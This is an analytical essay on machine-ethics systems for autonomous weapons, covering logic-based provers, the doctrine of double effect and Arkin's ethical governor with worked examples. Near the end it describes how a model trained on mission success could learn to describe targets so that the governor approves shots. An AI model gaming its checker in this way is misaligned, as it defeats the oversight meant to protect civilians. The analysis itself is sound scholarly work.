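Checking modules one at a time is not enough, as the example of a care robot with a new "empathy" module shows. The module gives the robot a duty to take care of its patient's needs. A second module adds that the patient needs money and that the robot has no legal way of earning any. According to the robot's own knowledge base, taking care of someone who needs money means giving them money, giving money requires having it, and the robot's only remaining way to get it is to sell drugs, which is illegal. The designers have forbidden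 illegal acts. Each module passes inspection separately, but a theorem prover that examines all the formulas together finds a contradiction.

The operating system could then reject the new module or try to repair the set of formulas. The proposed repair method looks for the smallest number of changes that would remove the contradiction. This seems risky because deleting the ban on illegal acts counts as one change, the same as deleting the duty to meet the patient's needs. Somebody therefore has to mark in advance which formulas the software may never delete.

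The authors had not built this layer into a real military or medical robot, because their laboratory had no access to the operating systems of such machines. Their working system ran alongside a robot's control software, which called on it only when a situation seemed ethically charged, and they conceded that this did not meet their own requirement. They compared removable ethics software to the speed limiters in cars, which owners disable with instructions from the internet. Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola (2021), in *AI Can Stop Mass Shootings, and More*, answered the same objection about guns by proposing to put the ethical controls into hardware that nobody can alter, and added that the challenge needed a longer discussion. Such hardware would stop a casual thief, but not a state that designs its own robots and does not want the layer.

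### Double effect as a set of formulas

A code of simple prohibitions cannot deal with one of the most common moral problems in war, an attack on a legitimate target that will also kill civilians. The law allows some of these attacks. Philosophers have traditionally approached such cases through the doctrine of double effect, under which harm may be permissible if it is foreseen but not intended, is not the means to the intended good, and is outweighed by that good. *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017) turns the doctrine into conditions that a theorem prover can check.

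1. **The action is not forbidden in itself.** Formally, this clause depends on what the prover *cannot* derive from the robot's background knowledge.
2. **The good outweighs the bad by a set margin.** Each effect f has a numerical value μ(f, y) at each moment y. The software adds up the values of the effects that the action starts, subtracts the values of those it ends, and sums the result over all moments up to a chosen horizon H:

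   Σ (from y = t + 1 to H) [ Σ μ(effects started, y) − Σ μ(effects ended, y) ] > γ

Here t is the time of the action and γ is a positive threshold that a person sets.
3. **The agent intends a good effect and no bad one.** The software looks for formulas that record the agent's intentions.
4. **The bad effects are not the means to the good ones.** The software removes every formula that mentions the people or objects involved in the bad effect. If the good effect then fails to occur, the bad effect was a means to it.
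5. **The action is unavoidable.** The agent would rather not be in a situation where it has to cause the harm. The informal statement includes this clause, but the program omits it because it requires difficult reasoning about what would have happened in other circumstances.

### An illustration: a mortar crew and a farmer

Suppose a drone finds three men firing a mortar at an aid post. Their next rounds will kill four people there. A missile would destroy the mortar and kill its crew, but it would also kill a farmer mending a pump nearby. In their tests, the authors gave each death a value of −1 and set the threshold γ at 0.5. This example uses the same numbers and counts each death once.

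The first clause is satisfied if nothing in the code forbids firing missiles at mortars. The second depends on how the software values the crew. If every death counts as −1, the strike saves four people and kills four, for a net value of 0, and the drone must not fire. The fourth clause would also fail, because the strike stops the shelling by killing the men who are doing it. To make the doctrine usable in war, a programmer has to give the death of an enemy fighter a value of zero. Only one of the four deaths then counts, so the net value is 4 − 1 = 3 and the strike passes. But somebody must already have told the software who is a fighter, so double effect cannot help with distinction.

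The third clause is easy to satisfy. In this system, an intention is a formula that the software derives from a duty programmers have entered. If the duty is to silence the mortar, the farmer's death is not among the drone's intentions. An officer who wanted the farmer dead could give the same order and the clause would still be satisfied. The system does not consider the officer's intention, although the doctrine was meant to judge people's intentions.

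To test the fourth clause, the software deletes its data about the farmer. The missile still destroys the mortar, so his death is a side effect. Suppose instead that the crew is in a deep cellar and the farmer is the leader's brother. Killing him would bring the men out to collect his body, and a second missile could then hit them. When the software deletes the farmer's data in this case, the men stay in the cellar. His death is therefore a means, and the software blocks the attack, even though the same people would die. Many people would draw the same moral distinction, which a program that only counted deaths would miss.

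The authors acknowledged that the deletion test also gives unintuitive results when the good and bad effects involve the same object. If the mortar stands in the courtyard of a farmhouse, for example, the destruction of the house is a bad effect. Deleting every formula about the house also deletes the one that locates the mortar there, so the software can no longer derive that the missile hits the mortar. It would wrongly classify the loss of the house as a means.

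Of the five clauses, the missing fifth is closest to the law's rule of precautions. If the farmer will finish with the pump and leave in a minute, before the next rounds are ready, the drone should wait, but the first four clauses don't require it to consider waiting.

### What the authors tested, and how fast it ran

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord tested their software on two simulated versions of the trolley problem, not on a military case. In both versions, a runaway trolley is heading for two people. In one, the agent can switch the trolley to a side track, where it will kill one person. In the other, the agent can push someone in front of the trolley to stop it. The software approved the switch and rejected the push, which failed only the fourth clause. Most people give the same answers in experiments.

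The two scenarios used 39 and 38 formulas. Simulating the events with and without the action took between 0.6 and 1.1 seconds per run. Checking the first and third clauses took 0.57 seconds for both scenarios together. Checking the fourth took 0.49 seconds for the switch and 0.055 for the push. In total, this took a little over four seconds, which is fast enough for many decisions about a strike, though perhaps not for shooting down an incoming missile. The times are harder to predict for a realistic number of formulas. In 2006, the group expected a practical application to need no more than about four million formulas.

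A later paper, *Automated argument adjudication to solve ethical problems in multi-agent environments* (Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola, 2021), presents a hypothetical scenario in which a NATO squad must decide whether to destroy a former hospital where terrorists may be preparing an attack on civilians. A high-altitude drone detects nobody inside. A faulty low-altitude drone reports that a person both is and is not inside. A soldier's wall-penetrating radar picks up two people who seem to be assembling a weapon. After a quick repair, the low-altitude drone identifies the men through a window as civilians working on a car engine. The system concludes that the strike does not satisfy the doctrine. The prover took between 2.9 and 3.8 seconds to process each report.

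The conclusion is correct, but partly by luck. Only the net-benefit clause was in question, and the system judged it largely by how many sources supported each side. Two sources counted against the strike at the end, but one of them, the high-altitude drone, had wrongly reported that the building was empty. Without its report, the count would have been one against one, and an earlier tie of that kind had reduced the system's confidence to the lowest level on its scale. The scenario also avoids the hardest part of proportionality. The system rules out the strike if any civilian is present, so it never has to weigh a bystander against the lives the strike might save.

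In the gun study, the same group simulated an AI that controls whether weapons can fire. The prover took less than a second to prove that a mass shooter's rifle must lock, and three seconds to prove that the police were permitted to shoot him to save four officers. The gun stays locked unless the software can prove that double effect justifies an exception.

### Choices that no program can always get right

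Some critics doubt that any amount of computing power would be enough. In *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014) constructed a case in which no program can always identify the better of two choices, even though one is clearly better, all the relevant information is available and nothing happens by chance.

In their story, an engineer with a criminal past delivers software for controlling a railway switch. A robot guard with the full source code should release her if the software can never send a train onto a track where people are working, and detain her if it can. The robot therefore has to determine whether a certain instruction in the program will ever run.

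The argument relies on Alan Turing's halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program, run on a given input, will eventually stop. Suppose that a program D could always answer this correctly. Someone could then write a program E that takes the text of any program, uses D to find out whether that program stops when given its own text, and then runs forever if the answer is yes and stops if it is no. When E is given its own text, it runs forever if D answers that it will stop, and stops if D answers that it will not. D is wrong in both cases, so it cannot exist.

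For any program B, we can write a switch controller that runs B for n steps when it receives a signal of length n. If B stops within those steps, the controller sends the train towards the workers. Each run is short, but some signal will cause a disaster if and only if B eventually stops. A guard that could correctly identify which of these controllers are safe would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

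The military version replaces the engineer with convoys of self-driving vehicles, some of which terrorists have hacked. Drones land on suspicious vehicles, inspect the autopilot software and use deadly force if and only if the software is malicious. Any such drone must sometimes fail to determine correctly whether the software is malicious.

The proof is sound, but it shows less than the title suggests. No program can be right in every case, but the proof doesn't establish that the errors must be fatal. A drone that attacks only when it has proved that the software is malicious will let some hacked convoys through, but it will never attack an innocent one if its proofs are sound and its information is correct. The 2006 method has the same cautious default. Englert and colleagues also conceded that the troublesome cases might be rare and artificial, and they did not claim that a human inspector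 would do better. They recommended that manufacturers supply a machine-checkable proof that their software meets its specification, which is feasible because checking a finished proof is much easier than deciding whether one exists.

Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre (2019), who work with undecidable logics, reported in *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* that undecidability often did not prevent efficient experiments, partly because many useful questions belong to simpler parts of the logic that software can always settle.

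Undecidability is a more serious problem for the 2017 version of double effect. Its first clause is satisfied when the prover fails to derive something, and no program can always establish that a derivation does not exist. In practice, engineers would set a time limit. A robot that runs out of time under the 2006 rule has no proof of permission and does not fire, but under the 2017 rule a timeout would count in favour of firing if the programmer treated it as a failed search. The part of the third clause that rules out bad intentions has the same weakness. The gun study's default, which keeps the weapon locked until there is a proof, would be a better choice for a military robot.

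Englert and colleagues also worried that a state whose weapon killed the wrong people might use their theorem to call the error mathematically unavoidable. That would be a bad excuse, because the state did not have to deploy the weapon.

### Turning what a robot sees into formulas

Perception is a more immediate problem. In *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind*, Briggs pointed out that even a perfect ethical reasoner will behave badly if it receives false information. He illustrated this with an imaginary robot that has only one rule, not to knock down a tower of soda cans that does not belong to its operator.

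The robot refuses an order to knock down the red tower, which belongs to someone else. The operator then steers it to a spot in front of the tower and orders it to drive forward. The robot knocks the tower down because it has no formula that links driving forward to the tower's destruction. The programmer can add one, but will then need others for towers hidden behind other towers and for towers that fall onto their neighbours. A robot that tried to work out every possible consequence before moving might never move. Philosophers and AI researchers call this the frame problem.

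The operator can also lie. If he says that the robot's colour sensor is broken and the tower is really green, a robot that accepts his claim will knock the tower down. A robot that relies on its own sensors will still accept a claim that the owner has just given the operator the tower. Briggs's next version stops accepting claims from an operator who has given an improper order. These lies don't work on it, but it becomes useless as soon as an honest operator forgets which tower is which. To tell a liar from someone who has made a mistake, the robot would have to work out what the operator knows and wants.

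Armed robots would face the same tricks from people with much stronger motives. An officer could describe a clinic as a command post, and an enemy could fake a surrender. In both cases, the prover would still produce valid proofs, but from false premises.

Bringsjord and colleagues replied that their reasoning begins only after other software has turned sensor data into formulas, and that they expected others to supply this perception because it is outside their expertise. Machine perception has improved a great deal since 2021, but a mistake in either perception or reasoning can still kill the person in front of the robot, whichever research group is responsible. Better cameras also don't stop people from lying to the robot. The 2017 system could not represent uncertainty, so it had to treat a man as either a civilian or not. The 2021 system improved on this by adding levels of confidence,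 but somebody still has to decide how confident the robot must be before it kills.

### Anything the robot knows may be relevant

Marcello Guarini, a philosopher, and Paul Bello, who co-authored the 2006 method, identified another difficulty in "Robotic Warfare", a chapter in *Robot Ethics* (2012). Where civilians are present, a robot often has to work out people's intentions to tell who is a combatant, and almost anything it knows might bear on whether a particular person is a threat.

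A man digging beside a road at two in the morning may be burying a bomb, or he may be a farmer clearing a ditch because the village shares its irrigation water and his turn comes at night. The irrigation schedule settles the question, but no programmer would have listed it among the facts relevant to targeting. In another case the deciding fact might be a wedding or a lost goat. Schieman raises much the same worry about "global reasoning" in applying the laws of war.

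This undermines the assumption that designers would know the robot's domain in advance, on which the 2006 estimate of four million formulas was based. They do know it for a hospital ward at night, and they might know it for a stretch of open sea with only warships on it, but in a village the relevant facts have no obvious boundary. One sensible reply is to use such robots only in places like that stretch of sea.

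Bringsjord and colleagues gave two answers to the related complaint that people have to write the system's knowledge by hand. They planned to connect the system to large existing databases of facts, and they thought automated reasoning might generate new knowledge from what the robot perceives. Databases would help with the irrigation schedule if someone had recorded it. It is unclear from either answer how the robot would recognise that the schedule mattered.

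### How much of this has been built

Tolmeijer and colleagues classified about 50 machine-ethics systems in their 2020 survey. Logical reasoning was the most common technique, and only about a tenth relied purely on learning. More than half had no evaluation or only an informal one, such as a few example scenarios. Among the rest, about half had been tested against the judgements of experts, ordinary people or the law, and about half came with some kind of formal proof. Roughly three in four needed a person to prepare the input by hand, the step that worried Briggs. The survey listed only two systems designed specifically for military use.

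The survey also noted that a proof of correct behaviour depends on a correct, widely accepted specification. Software engineers can often write one for a braking system, but people disagree about the right specification for the killing of a bystander.

Later work has made the logic easier to change. The LogiKEy framework of Benzmüller and colleagues lets researchers write a deontic logic and a legal or moral theory inside general-purpose theorem provers, and replace either one without building a new prover. A planner proposes actions, and a separate ethical reasoner checks the critical ones before the machine carries them out. The planner can be a neural network because the reasoner examines the proposed action, not how the planner chose it. Their case studies covered European data-protection law and a philosophical theory of rights. The closest military counterpart is software that checks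 the orders for a naval mission before the mission starts.

Double effect fits this arrangement less well because it requires access to the planner's intentions. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord said it would be impossible to verify a complete black box, which takes in sensor data and puts out actions. Engineers could have the system report its intentions, but they would then depend on the report being accurate.

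In 2006, Bringsjord and colleagues wrote that machines could not work directly with natural language and would not do so in the foreseeable future, so people had to translate the code into logic. Language models can now draft that translation. They also encode much of the everyday knowledge about ditches and irrigation that no programmer would think to enter. An engineer could use a model to turn the rules of engagement and a description of the scene into formulas, and then use a prover to check whether the strike is permissible.

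The prover would catch errors in the reasoning but not in the translation into formulas. Suppose that a rule protects ambulances unless the enemy is using them to attack and has ignored a warning. If the model leaves out the condition about the warning, the prover may correctly derive that the robot can fire on an ambulance without a warning. A lawyer could compare the formulas with the original rules before the mission, but nobody would have time to check the description of the scene, which changes from second to second.

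## A check inside the robot that can block lethal force

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, designed an ethical governor that sits between an armed robot's control software and its weapons. It checks each proposed lethal action against the law of war and the rules of engagement, and can block those that are not permitted. Arkin named it after James Watt's governor, which kept a steam engine running within safe limits. The US Army Research Office gave the project $300,000 over three years, far less than Arkin had received for any earlier defence project, according to Communications of the ACM.

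Arkin's final report on the project, *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (2009), described the software as an artificial "conscience". The word overstates what the program does, which is compare a proposed shot with a list of rules. The program uses ordinary predicate logic, which is simpler than the logic Bringsjord and colleagues used. In *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, Arkin, Ulam and Wagner chose it because they thought the law and the rules of engagement state fairly clearly what they require and forbid. Critics of the governor mostly doubt that the rules are this clear, or that a robot can see well enough to apply them.

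### Lethal responses and the constraints on them

Arkin calls the set of all responses a robot can produce P. Some of these responses are lethal, and they form the subset P_lethal. A set of constraints, C, divides the lethal responses into those that satisfy the constraints and those that do not:

P_lethal = P_l-ethical ∪ P_l-unethical

The permissible responses are all the non-lethal ones together with the lethal ones that satisfy C:

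P_permissible = P − P_l-unethical

The governor must ensure that every response reaching the robot's motors and weapons is in P_permissible. If the control software proposes a shot in P_l-unethical, the governor replaces it with the null response, ∅, or with an acceptable alternative. Non-lethal responses pass automatically, so the governor would not stop a robot from parking across the only road to a hospital.

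Each constraint in C is a short record. It states whether the constraint is a prohibition or an obligation, where it comes from and whether it is active on this mission. It also contains a description in English and a formula for the software. In the prototype, one prohibition has an English text that forbids attacks on cultural property, including buildings dedicated to religion or art. Its formula is:

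TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark

"Discriminated" here means that the robot has identified the target as an enemy one. If both parts are true, the robot must not fire.

The robot keeps constraints from the law of war in a long-term store, and two people must authorise any change to them. It keeps constraints from the rules of engagement in a short-term store, because commanders rewrite them for each mission.

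### One proposed shot

Suppose a drone's control software proposes firing at a group of men. The governor evaluates the shot only if commanders have authorised lethal force, there is a military need and somebody has accepted responsibility. A separate component, the responsibility advisor, informs operators what they are taking responsibility for.

The governor first gathers evidence. The drone's perception system gives each possible target a label, such as "combatant", and a certainty, λ. Before the mission, people set a minimum certainty, τ, for each label. If λ is below τ, the drone must not fire, but it can move to get a better view. The software also uses maps and mission data to produce statements such as "target within kill zone" or "target near a medical facility". It updates these statements each time the control software proposes an action.

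Next, the governor tests the formula for every active prohibition and blocks the shot if any of them is true. If the target is a man who has surrendered or is too badly wounded to fight, the drone sends friendly forces a request to take him prisoner.

The prohibitions depend heavily on the evidence being complete. If nobody has marked a cemetery on the map, the software will not produce the statement that the target is near one, and the prohibition will presumably never apply. A missing fact about a protected place therefore makes the governor more likely to permit firing, whereas a robot using the 2006 method of Bringsjord and colleagues does not act unless it has a proof of permission.

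Even when a shot would break no prohibition, the drone may fire only if at least one active rule of engagement *obliges* it to use force. It therefore holds its fire unless someone has told it to attack targets of this kind. This gives less protection when commanders write the obligations broadly. One obligation in the tests, for example, required the drone to engage enemy convoys, so it covered every enemy convoy.

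The governor then estimates collateral damage. It starts with the weapon most likely to destroy the target and tries each release position that would do so. It discards any position that would break a prohibition, for example because the blast would damage a hospital. From the rest, it picks the position with the least expected harm, counting casualties and damage to buildings.

The acceptable level of that harm depends on the target's military necessity, which a person scores from 1 to 5. In the prototype, a target at level 1 justified no collateral damage, level 2 allowed low damage, and levels 3 and 4 allowed medium damage. Level 5 allowed high damage, the top category, so the table set no limit on civilian deaths for level 5 targets. Arkin's team described these values as purely hypothetical.

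If the harm is too great, the governor tries a less effective weapon. If it finds an acceptable combination of weapon and position, it lets the drone fire. Otherwise it issues the null response and the drone resumes its mission. The governor also reports which constraint caused the refusal, so the planning software can look for another approach and the operator knows why the drone did not fire.

### The simulated cemetery and convoy

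Arkin's team tested the governor in MissionLab, a simulator for autonomous robots. They set the drone's control software to attack every enemy target it identified, so the governor was the only restraint.

The first scenario is loosely based on the 2006 funeral in Afghanistan. The simulated drone finds enemy soldiers at a funeral, inside a zone where it may attack. The cemetery counts as a cultural landmark, so the prohibition applies and the governor blocks the attack.

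This matches what US forces did, but the prototype attributes its prohibition to the law of war, which probably would have allowed the real strike. The difference would matter to a commander because the same formula would stop the drone from firing at a mortar crew set up among the graves.

In the second scenario, the drone finds an enemy convoy between a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a stationary taxi. The governor rejects a release position from which a 500-pound bomb would damage the hospital and keeps searching until it finds one that spares both buildings. It then permits the attack, although the people in the taxi may die.

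The scenarios show that the software applies its rules as the team intended. They do not test whether a drone could recognise a funeral or an enemy convoy, because the simulator supplied those identifications. Nobody in the simulation hid, lied or pretended to surrender. The team also invented the weapon data, including the blast sizes and each weapon's chance of destroying a convoy. That chance was 2% for the chain gun, 20% for a Hellfire missile and 90% for the bomb. The tests did not compare the robot with soldiers facing the same choices, although Arkin's main argument for the project depends on that comparison. He told Weng (2017), in *Technical challenges in machine ethics*, that the prototype was only meant to prove the concept and that nobody intended to deploy it.

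### An illustration: three trucks and a taxi

All the numbers in this example are invented. A drone sees three trucks and labels them as enemy vehicles with a certainty of 0.94, above the minimum of 0.90. The trucks are in the permitted zone, and an active obligation covers convoys. A commander has set the military necessity at 2, so only low collateral damage is acceptable, which the commander's staff have defined as no more than one expected civilian death.

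| Weapon and release position | Breaks a prohibition? | Expected civilian deaths | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb, directly overhead | Yes, it would damage a clinic | Not calculated | Rejected |
| Bomb, from the south | No | 3.0 | Worse than the next position |
| Bomb, from the south-west | No | 0.8 | Chosen |
| Missile, best position | No | 0.1 | Never examined |

The governor permits the bomb without evaluating the missile, because it moves to a less effective weapon only when the first one fails. A commander might still prefer the bomb because it is more likely to destroy the trucks, but somebody ought to weigh that advantage against the extra risk to the people in the taxi. The legal rule of precautions requires attackers to consider such choices.

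The published algorithm also ignores the remaining uncertainty about the trucks once they have passed the minimum, although there is still a 6% chance that they are not enemy vehicles. If in that case they are civilian trucks carrying six people, all of whom the bomb would kill, this chance adds 0.06 × 6 = 0.36 expected civilian deaths. The total is 0.8 + 0.36 = 1.16, which is over the limit, so the governor should have rejected the bomb.

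An engineer could easily repair both faults by making the software compare all the weapons and carry the uncertainty through to the damage estimate. The second repair works only if the figure of 0.94 is calibrated, meaning that about 94 of every 100 targets with that score are enemy vehicles. Engineers can check this on test data, but the enemy has a strong incentive to make the next battlefield look different from it.

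### A guilt score that removes weapons

Some of the governor's predictions will be wrong, so Arkin and Patrick Ulam added an ethical adaptor, which compares the damage a strike caused with the damage the governor predicted. If the actual damage exceeds the prediction by more than a set amount, the adaptor raises a number called guilt. Arkin and colleagues stressed that the robot does not feel anything.

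They adapted the calculation from a psychological model of human guilt:

Guilt added = a × (w₁n₁ + w₂n₂ + w₃n₃ + w₄n₄ + c − θ)

Here n₁ is the number of friendly casualties and n₂ the number of civilian casualties. n₃ measures how far civilian casualties exceeded what the target's importance allowed, and n₄ measures the same for damage to buildings. Each w is a weight. The term c reflects criticism from operators, and θ is a threshold set for the robot before the mission. The factor a falls from 1 to 0.75 to 0.5 as the mission becomes more important.

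In the main test, a robotic helicopter bombs an enemy unit after predicting no harm to civilians. Troops on the ground then find that the bomb has killed two civilians, and the robot's own sensors show a badly damaged building. The test left out c and θ and used weights of 1 for each civilian casualty, 50 for excess casualties and 25 for excess damage. Each excess was one step above the prediction, and there were no friendly casualties:

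0.75 × (2 × 1 + 1 × 50 + 1 × 25) = 57.75

The guilt score passes the limit for the most destructive class of weapon, so the adaptor disables the helicopter's bombs. The helicopter attacks a second target with missiles and again causes unexpected civilian deaths. The guilt score reaches its maximum of 100, and the adaptor disables every weapon. The helicopter can then only observe and report until an operator overrides the restriction or people review the mission. The score can't fall during a mission unless an operator intervenes.

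Disabling weapons after an unexpected death is a sensible precaution, because the death suggests that something is wrong with the robot's predictions. But "guilt" is a misleading name for the score. The two deaths contribute only 1.5 of the 57.75 points, and the rest comes from the error in the prediction. A strike that killed twenty civilians exactly as predicted would add nothing, since the adaptor acts only when the outcome is unexpected. The designers chose all the weights arbitrarily, so a different choice could have made the deaths count for much more.

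The adaptor also does not correct the mistake. If the helicopter cannot detect people inside buildings, it will also miss them when it chooses where to fire a missile, as may have happened in the test. Arkin told Weng that his team deliberately left out learning during military missions because it feared a robot would start to generalise about whom it could attack. That seems right, but it means civilians must die unexpectedly at least once before the adaptor does anything. If nobody can get close enough to count the dead, the score may not rise at all.

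### Whether robots need only behave better than soldiers

Arkin did not expect any of this to work perfectly. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, he argued that robots need only obey the law of war more reliably than soldiers do, a standard Lin and colleagues also set. If robots met that standard, fewer civilians would die, and refusing to use them would be hard to justify.

He gave six reasons for thinking robots could reach this standard:

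- They do not have to protect themselves, so they can hold their fire when they are unsure.
- They can carry better sensors than human eyes and ears.
- They feel no fear or anger.
- They need not suffer from "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress ignore whatever contradicts what they expect. Arkin thought it had contributed to the USS *Vincennes* shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988.
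- They can combine information from many sources quickly.
- They can watch the soldiers around them and report misconduct.

Several of these reasons do not require an autonomous weapon. An unarmed robot can report misconduct, and a human gunner can use better sensors. A drone pilot thousands of miles away is already safe, so he or she can also wait before firing. Arkin answers that crews have still abused such aircraft, and that distance can make killing feel unreal. The argument for letting the robot choose then rests mainly on human emotion and bias. A machine has no emotions to cloud its judgement, but it can have its own version of scenario fulfilment. A classifier trained on pictures in which pick-up trucks usually carry fighters will tend to classify the people in the next pick-up truck as fighters.

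Most of Arkin's evidence about soldiers comes from the US Army survey of troops in Iraq that Lin and colleagues also cited. Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect. Well over a third of each group would allow torture in some circumstances, and 17% thought all non-combatants should be treated as insurgents. Troops with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to mistreat civilians as those with low levels.

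The figures are alarming, but they don't include a rate of mistaken shootings to compare robots against. The survey measured only attitudes and mistreatment that respondents admitted to, such as kicking a non-combatant or damaging property unnecessarily.

Arkin's evidence also comes from a different kind of war than the one he wants robots to fight. He told Weng that armed forces should use these systems in intense combat between states and not in counter-insurgency, where fighters live among civilians. The troops in the survey were fighting a counter-insurgency in Iraq. Their conduct is therefore a poor guide to how soldiers would behave in the battles where Arkin would replace them, and his robots would not be used where the survey found the problem.

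His article also contains evidence of human restraint. It cites S. L. A. Marshall's claim that only 15% of the American soldiers interviewed after fighting in the Second World War had fired at the enemy, although 80% had the chance. Historians have since questioned that figure. But if soldiers are often reluctant to kill, their reluctance has probably saved civilians as well as enemies, and a robot would not share it. Some atrocities are also government policy, and a governor cannot prevent those if the same government writes its constraints.

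People may not accept Arkin's standard. His own project surveyed roboticists, soldiers, policymakers and the public online, and Arkin reported that 66% of participants wanted robots to meet higher ethical standards than soldiers, and 56% found it unacceptable for an autonomous robot to take human life. The sample was far from representative, since only 11% were women and the typical participant was a young man who liked technology. Such a group would probably be unusually favourable to robots.

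### Telling a civilian from a fighter

The procedure depends on how the drone labels its target. Bellaby (2021), in *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?*, quotes the roboticist Noel Sharkey, a prominent critic of autonomous weapons, who argued in 2012 that sensors might show that something was human but "could not tell us much else". If so, the governor would apply rules about combatants and civilians without data showing which of the two the target was.

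Arkin largely agreed about the technology of the time. He and his colleagues wrote that accurate identification was beyond the state of the art in most situations. They assumed it would eventually become possible and designed the governor for that future. This is a reasonable way to do research, but the governor does not answer Sharkey's objection because it depends on someone else solving the identification problem first.

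Arkin's other reply is to limit where the robots go. He told Weng that he had always advocated very narrow uses, such as clearing a building or countering snipers. This reduces the number of rules a robot needs but does not necessarily make people easier to identify. A robot clearing a building may have a second to tell whether a man is reaching for a rifle or for his child, while a robot hunting warships on the open sea has much more time and its targets are easier to identify.

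Sharkey also doubted that a machine could judge proportionality. He accepted that it might be easy to calculate which weapon would have a given physical effect on a given target, but he thought the questions about what effect force would have in the wider context of a battle were endless. The governor can estimate blast damage, but it relies on a person to score the target's importance and on another judgement about how much harm counts as "low". Because civilian deaths and military advantage have no agreed common measure, engineers cannot test whether the table is correct and can only ask whether people would accept its results.

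Arkin replies that a human assigns the military necessity, so the robot never has to judge how important a target is. This answers the objection for a target whose value stays the same, such as a fixed radar station. It works less well for a convoy, whose value can change. If a commander scores the convoy at dawn and it turns back for home at noon, destroying it may be worth much less, but the drone would still be using the old score.

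### From the legal text to the formula

Even a robot with perfect eyesight would need the right rules, and some legal rules are hard to turn into formulas. Schieman gives the example of an article in Additional Protocol I that requires forces at sea or in the air to take "all reasonable precautions" to avoid civilian losses. Depending on how "reasonable" is read, the rule can be very strict or require almost nothing. The governor has no formula for the word. The closest thing it has is its search for a release position, but a lawyer would still want to know whether that search is reasonable.

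Some rules also have meanings that a newcomer could not learn from the wording alone. A 1907 treaty forbids killing enemies "treacherously", which lawyers have generally read as a ban on assassination. A programmer who translated only the treaty's wording into code would miss that ban.

The law's wording and its purpose can also lead to different decisions. The Geneva Conventions protect medical vehicles that carry a recognised emblem. In counter-insurgency operations, according to Schieman, rules of engagement have often let soldiers fire on unmarked vehicles even when they seemed to be giving medical care, because fighters used such vehicles to recover weapons. But the people inside may have needed the same protection. A governor that prohibited attacks only on vehicles marked with a red cross would let the drone fire on an unmarked van full of wounded men while its software worked as designed.

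In a chapter of UNODA (2017), a collection from the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs, Arkin grants that ethical rules are usually abstract, open to interpretation and liable to conflict. He replies that a robot needs only the few rules relevant to its narrow task. For clearing a room, these include not shooting civilians or anyone who has surrendered. These rules are short, but most of the difficulty is in determining who is a civilian and who has surrendered.

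A bolder defence is that the robot does not have to follow the law, as long as it acts as the law requires. If a machine trained on lawful decisions never attacks civilians, it may not matter whether it represents a rule against attacking them. Schieman has some sympathy with this view but worries that the machine might have learned only a weaker rule, against attacking civilians in circumstances like those in its training data. This would give the same results as a rule against ever attacking civilians until an unusual case arose.

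The governor does better than a purely learned system here because anyone can read its prohibitions. But the protection is only partial, because a trained classifier determines when the rule's key term, TargetDiscriminated, is true. Even if the rule is absolute, that term has the same hidden exceptions that worry Schieman.

### Who answers for a permitted shot

Bellaby objects to the idea that the machine makes a moral decision. An autonomous weapon may select a target without help, but unlike a soldier, who can refuse an order, it cannot reflect on its basic instructions and reject them. It is therefore not a full moral agent and cannot take the blame. Responsibility stays with people, chiefly the commanders who send the weapon and the politicians who allow its use. Yet machine learning can leave those people unable to control or reasonably predict the particular decision to kill.

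Bellaby argues that giving the machine true autonomy would not help, because no army would want a weapon that could question everything. Such a weapon might conclude that its own side was in the wrong, or even that killing its owners would do the least harm overall.

Arkin does not claim that his robot is a moral agent. In his UNODA chapter, autonomy means only that people have delegated a decision to a machine they programmed, and commanders still define its mission. *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) proposed the advisor that shows operators what they are responsible for.

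The governor also gives people more control than Bellaby allows for. Commanders can read its rules, switch them on or off and see which one stopped a shot. Bellaby acknowledges that commanders already answer for soldiers whose actions they cannot fully direct. But a soldier who shoots a prisoner can also be put on trial. If a robot shot one, the people who set its threshold and approved its classifier would have to answer for the whole error, though they may have done that work years earlier and with reasonable care. Warning an officer of this risk makes it fairer to hold the officer responsible, but it gives the officer no more control over what the classifier detects.

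None of Arkin's replies would satisfy people who think that being killed by a machine violates human dignity even when the machine makes no mistake.

### What the models of 2025 and 2026 change

In 2017, Arkin thought that such ethical software was probably "a decade or two away" from use in battle. Nearly a decade later, machines are far better at describing images, and Sharkey's remark that sensors reveal little more than that something is human is out of date. A current model that takes both images and text can often identify a probable funeral from an image of men around an open grave, or a man who has his hands up and no visible weapon.

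This helps most where a person's status is visible. A camera can show surrender, wounds, stretchers and hospital markings, so a governor that used such a model could apply those prohibitions much more often. It could also notice a cemetery that nobody had put on the map. A picture cannot show whether a farmer on a motorcycle is carrying messages for a militia. A better model may guess better from his route and phone calls, but distinction would then depend on patterns of behaviour that innocent people can share.

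Language models also weaken part of Schieman's case. They can explain how lawyers have interpreted "treacherously", compare several rules and apply them to a case nobody listed in advance. Schieman wrote that learned systems struggled to extend what they had learned to new tasks, a fair criticism of older networks but a much weaker one now. Schieman also allowed that machines might overcome these difficulties sooner than expected. Hidden exceptions remain a worry, because a model that explains a rule correctly may still misapply it, and its explanation may not reveal why.

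A model could describe the scene so that the governor can check a proposed shot against Arkin's fixed prohibitions, much as a model could describe it for a theorem prover. Engineers would need to use a separate model to propose shots. If one model did both jobs and its training rewarded successful missions, it could learn to describe targets in ways that get shots approved. The governor would then approve all of those shots, because its only information about the battlefield is the statements it receives.

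## Advice and checks before a mission

Arkin's ethical governor permits no lethal force until someone has accepted responsibility for the mission. Arkin's team built the responsibility advisor to make that acceptance explicit, and the operator still makes the decision. Researchers at the US Naval Postgraduate School in Monterey, California, also leave the decision to an officer, but their software first checks the mission orders for errors. Both designs depend on the assumption, which some philosophers reject, that an officer who understands the orders can fairly be held responsible for what a machine does hours later.

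### Five steps before launch

Arkin and colleagues built part of the advisor into MissionLab, the simulator where they also tested the governor. An operator who wants to launch a mission goes through five steps.

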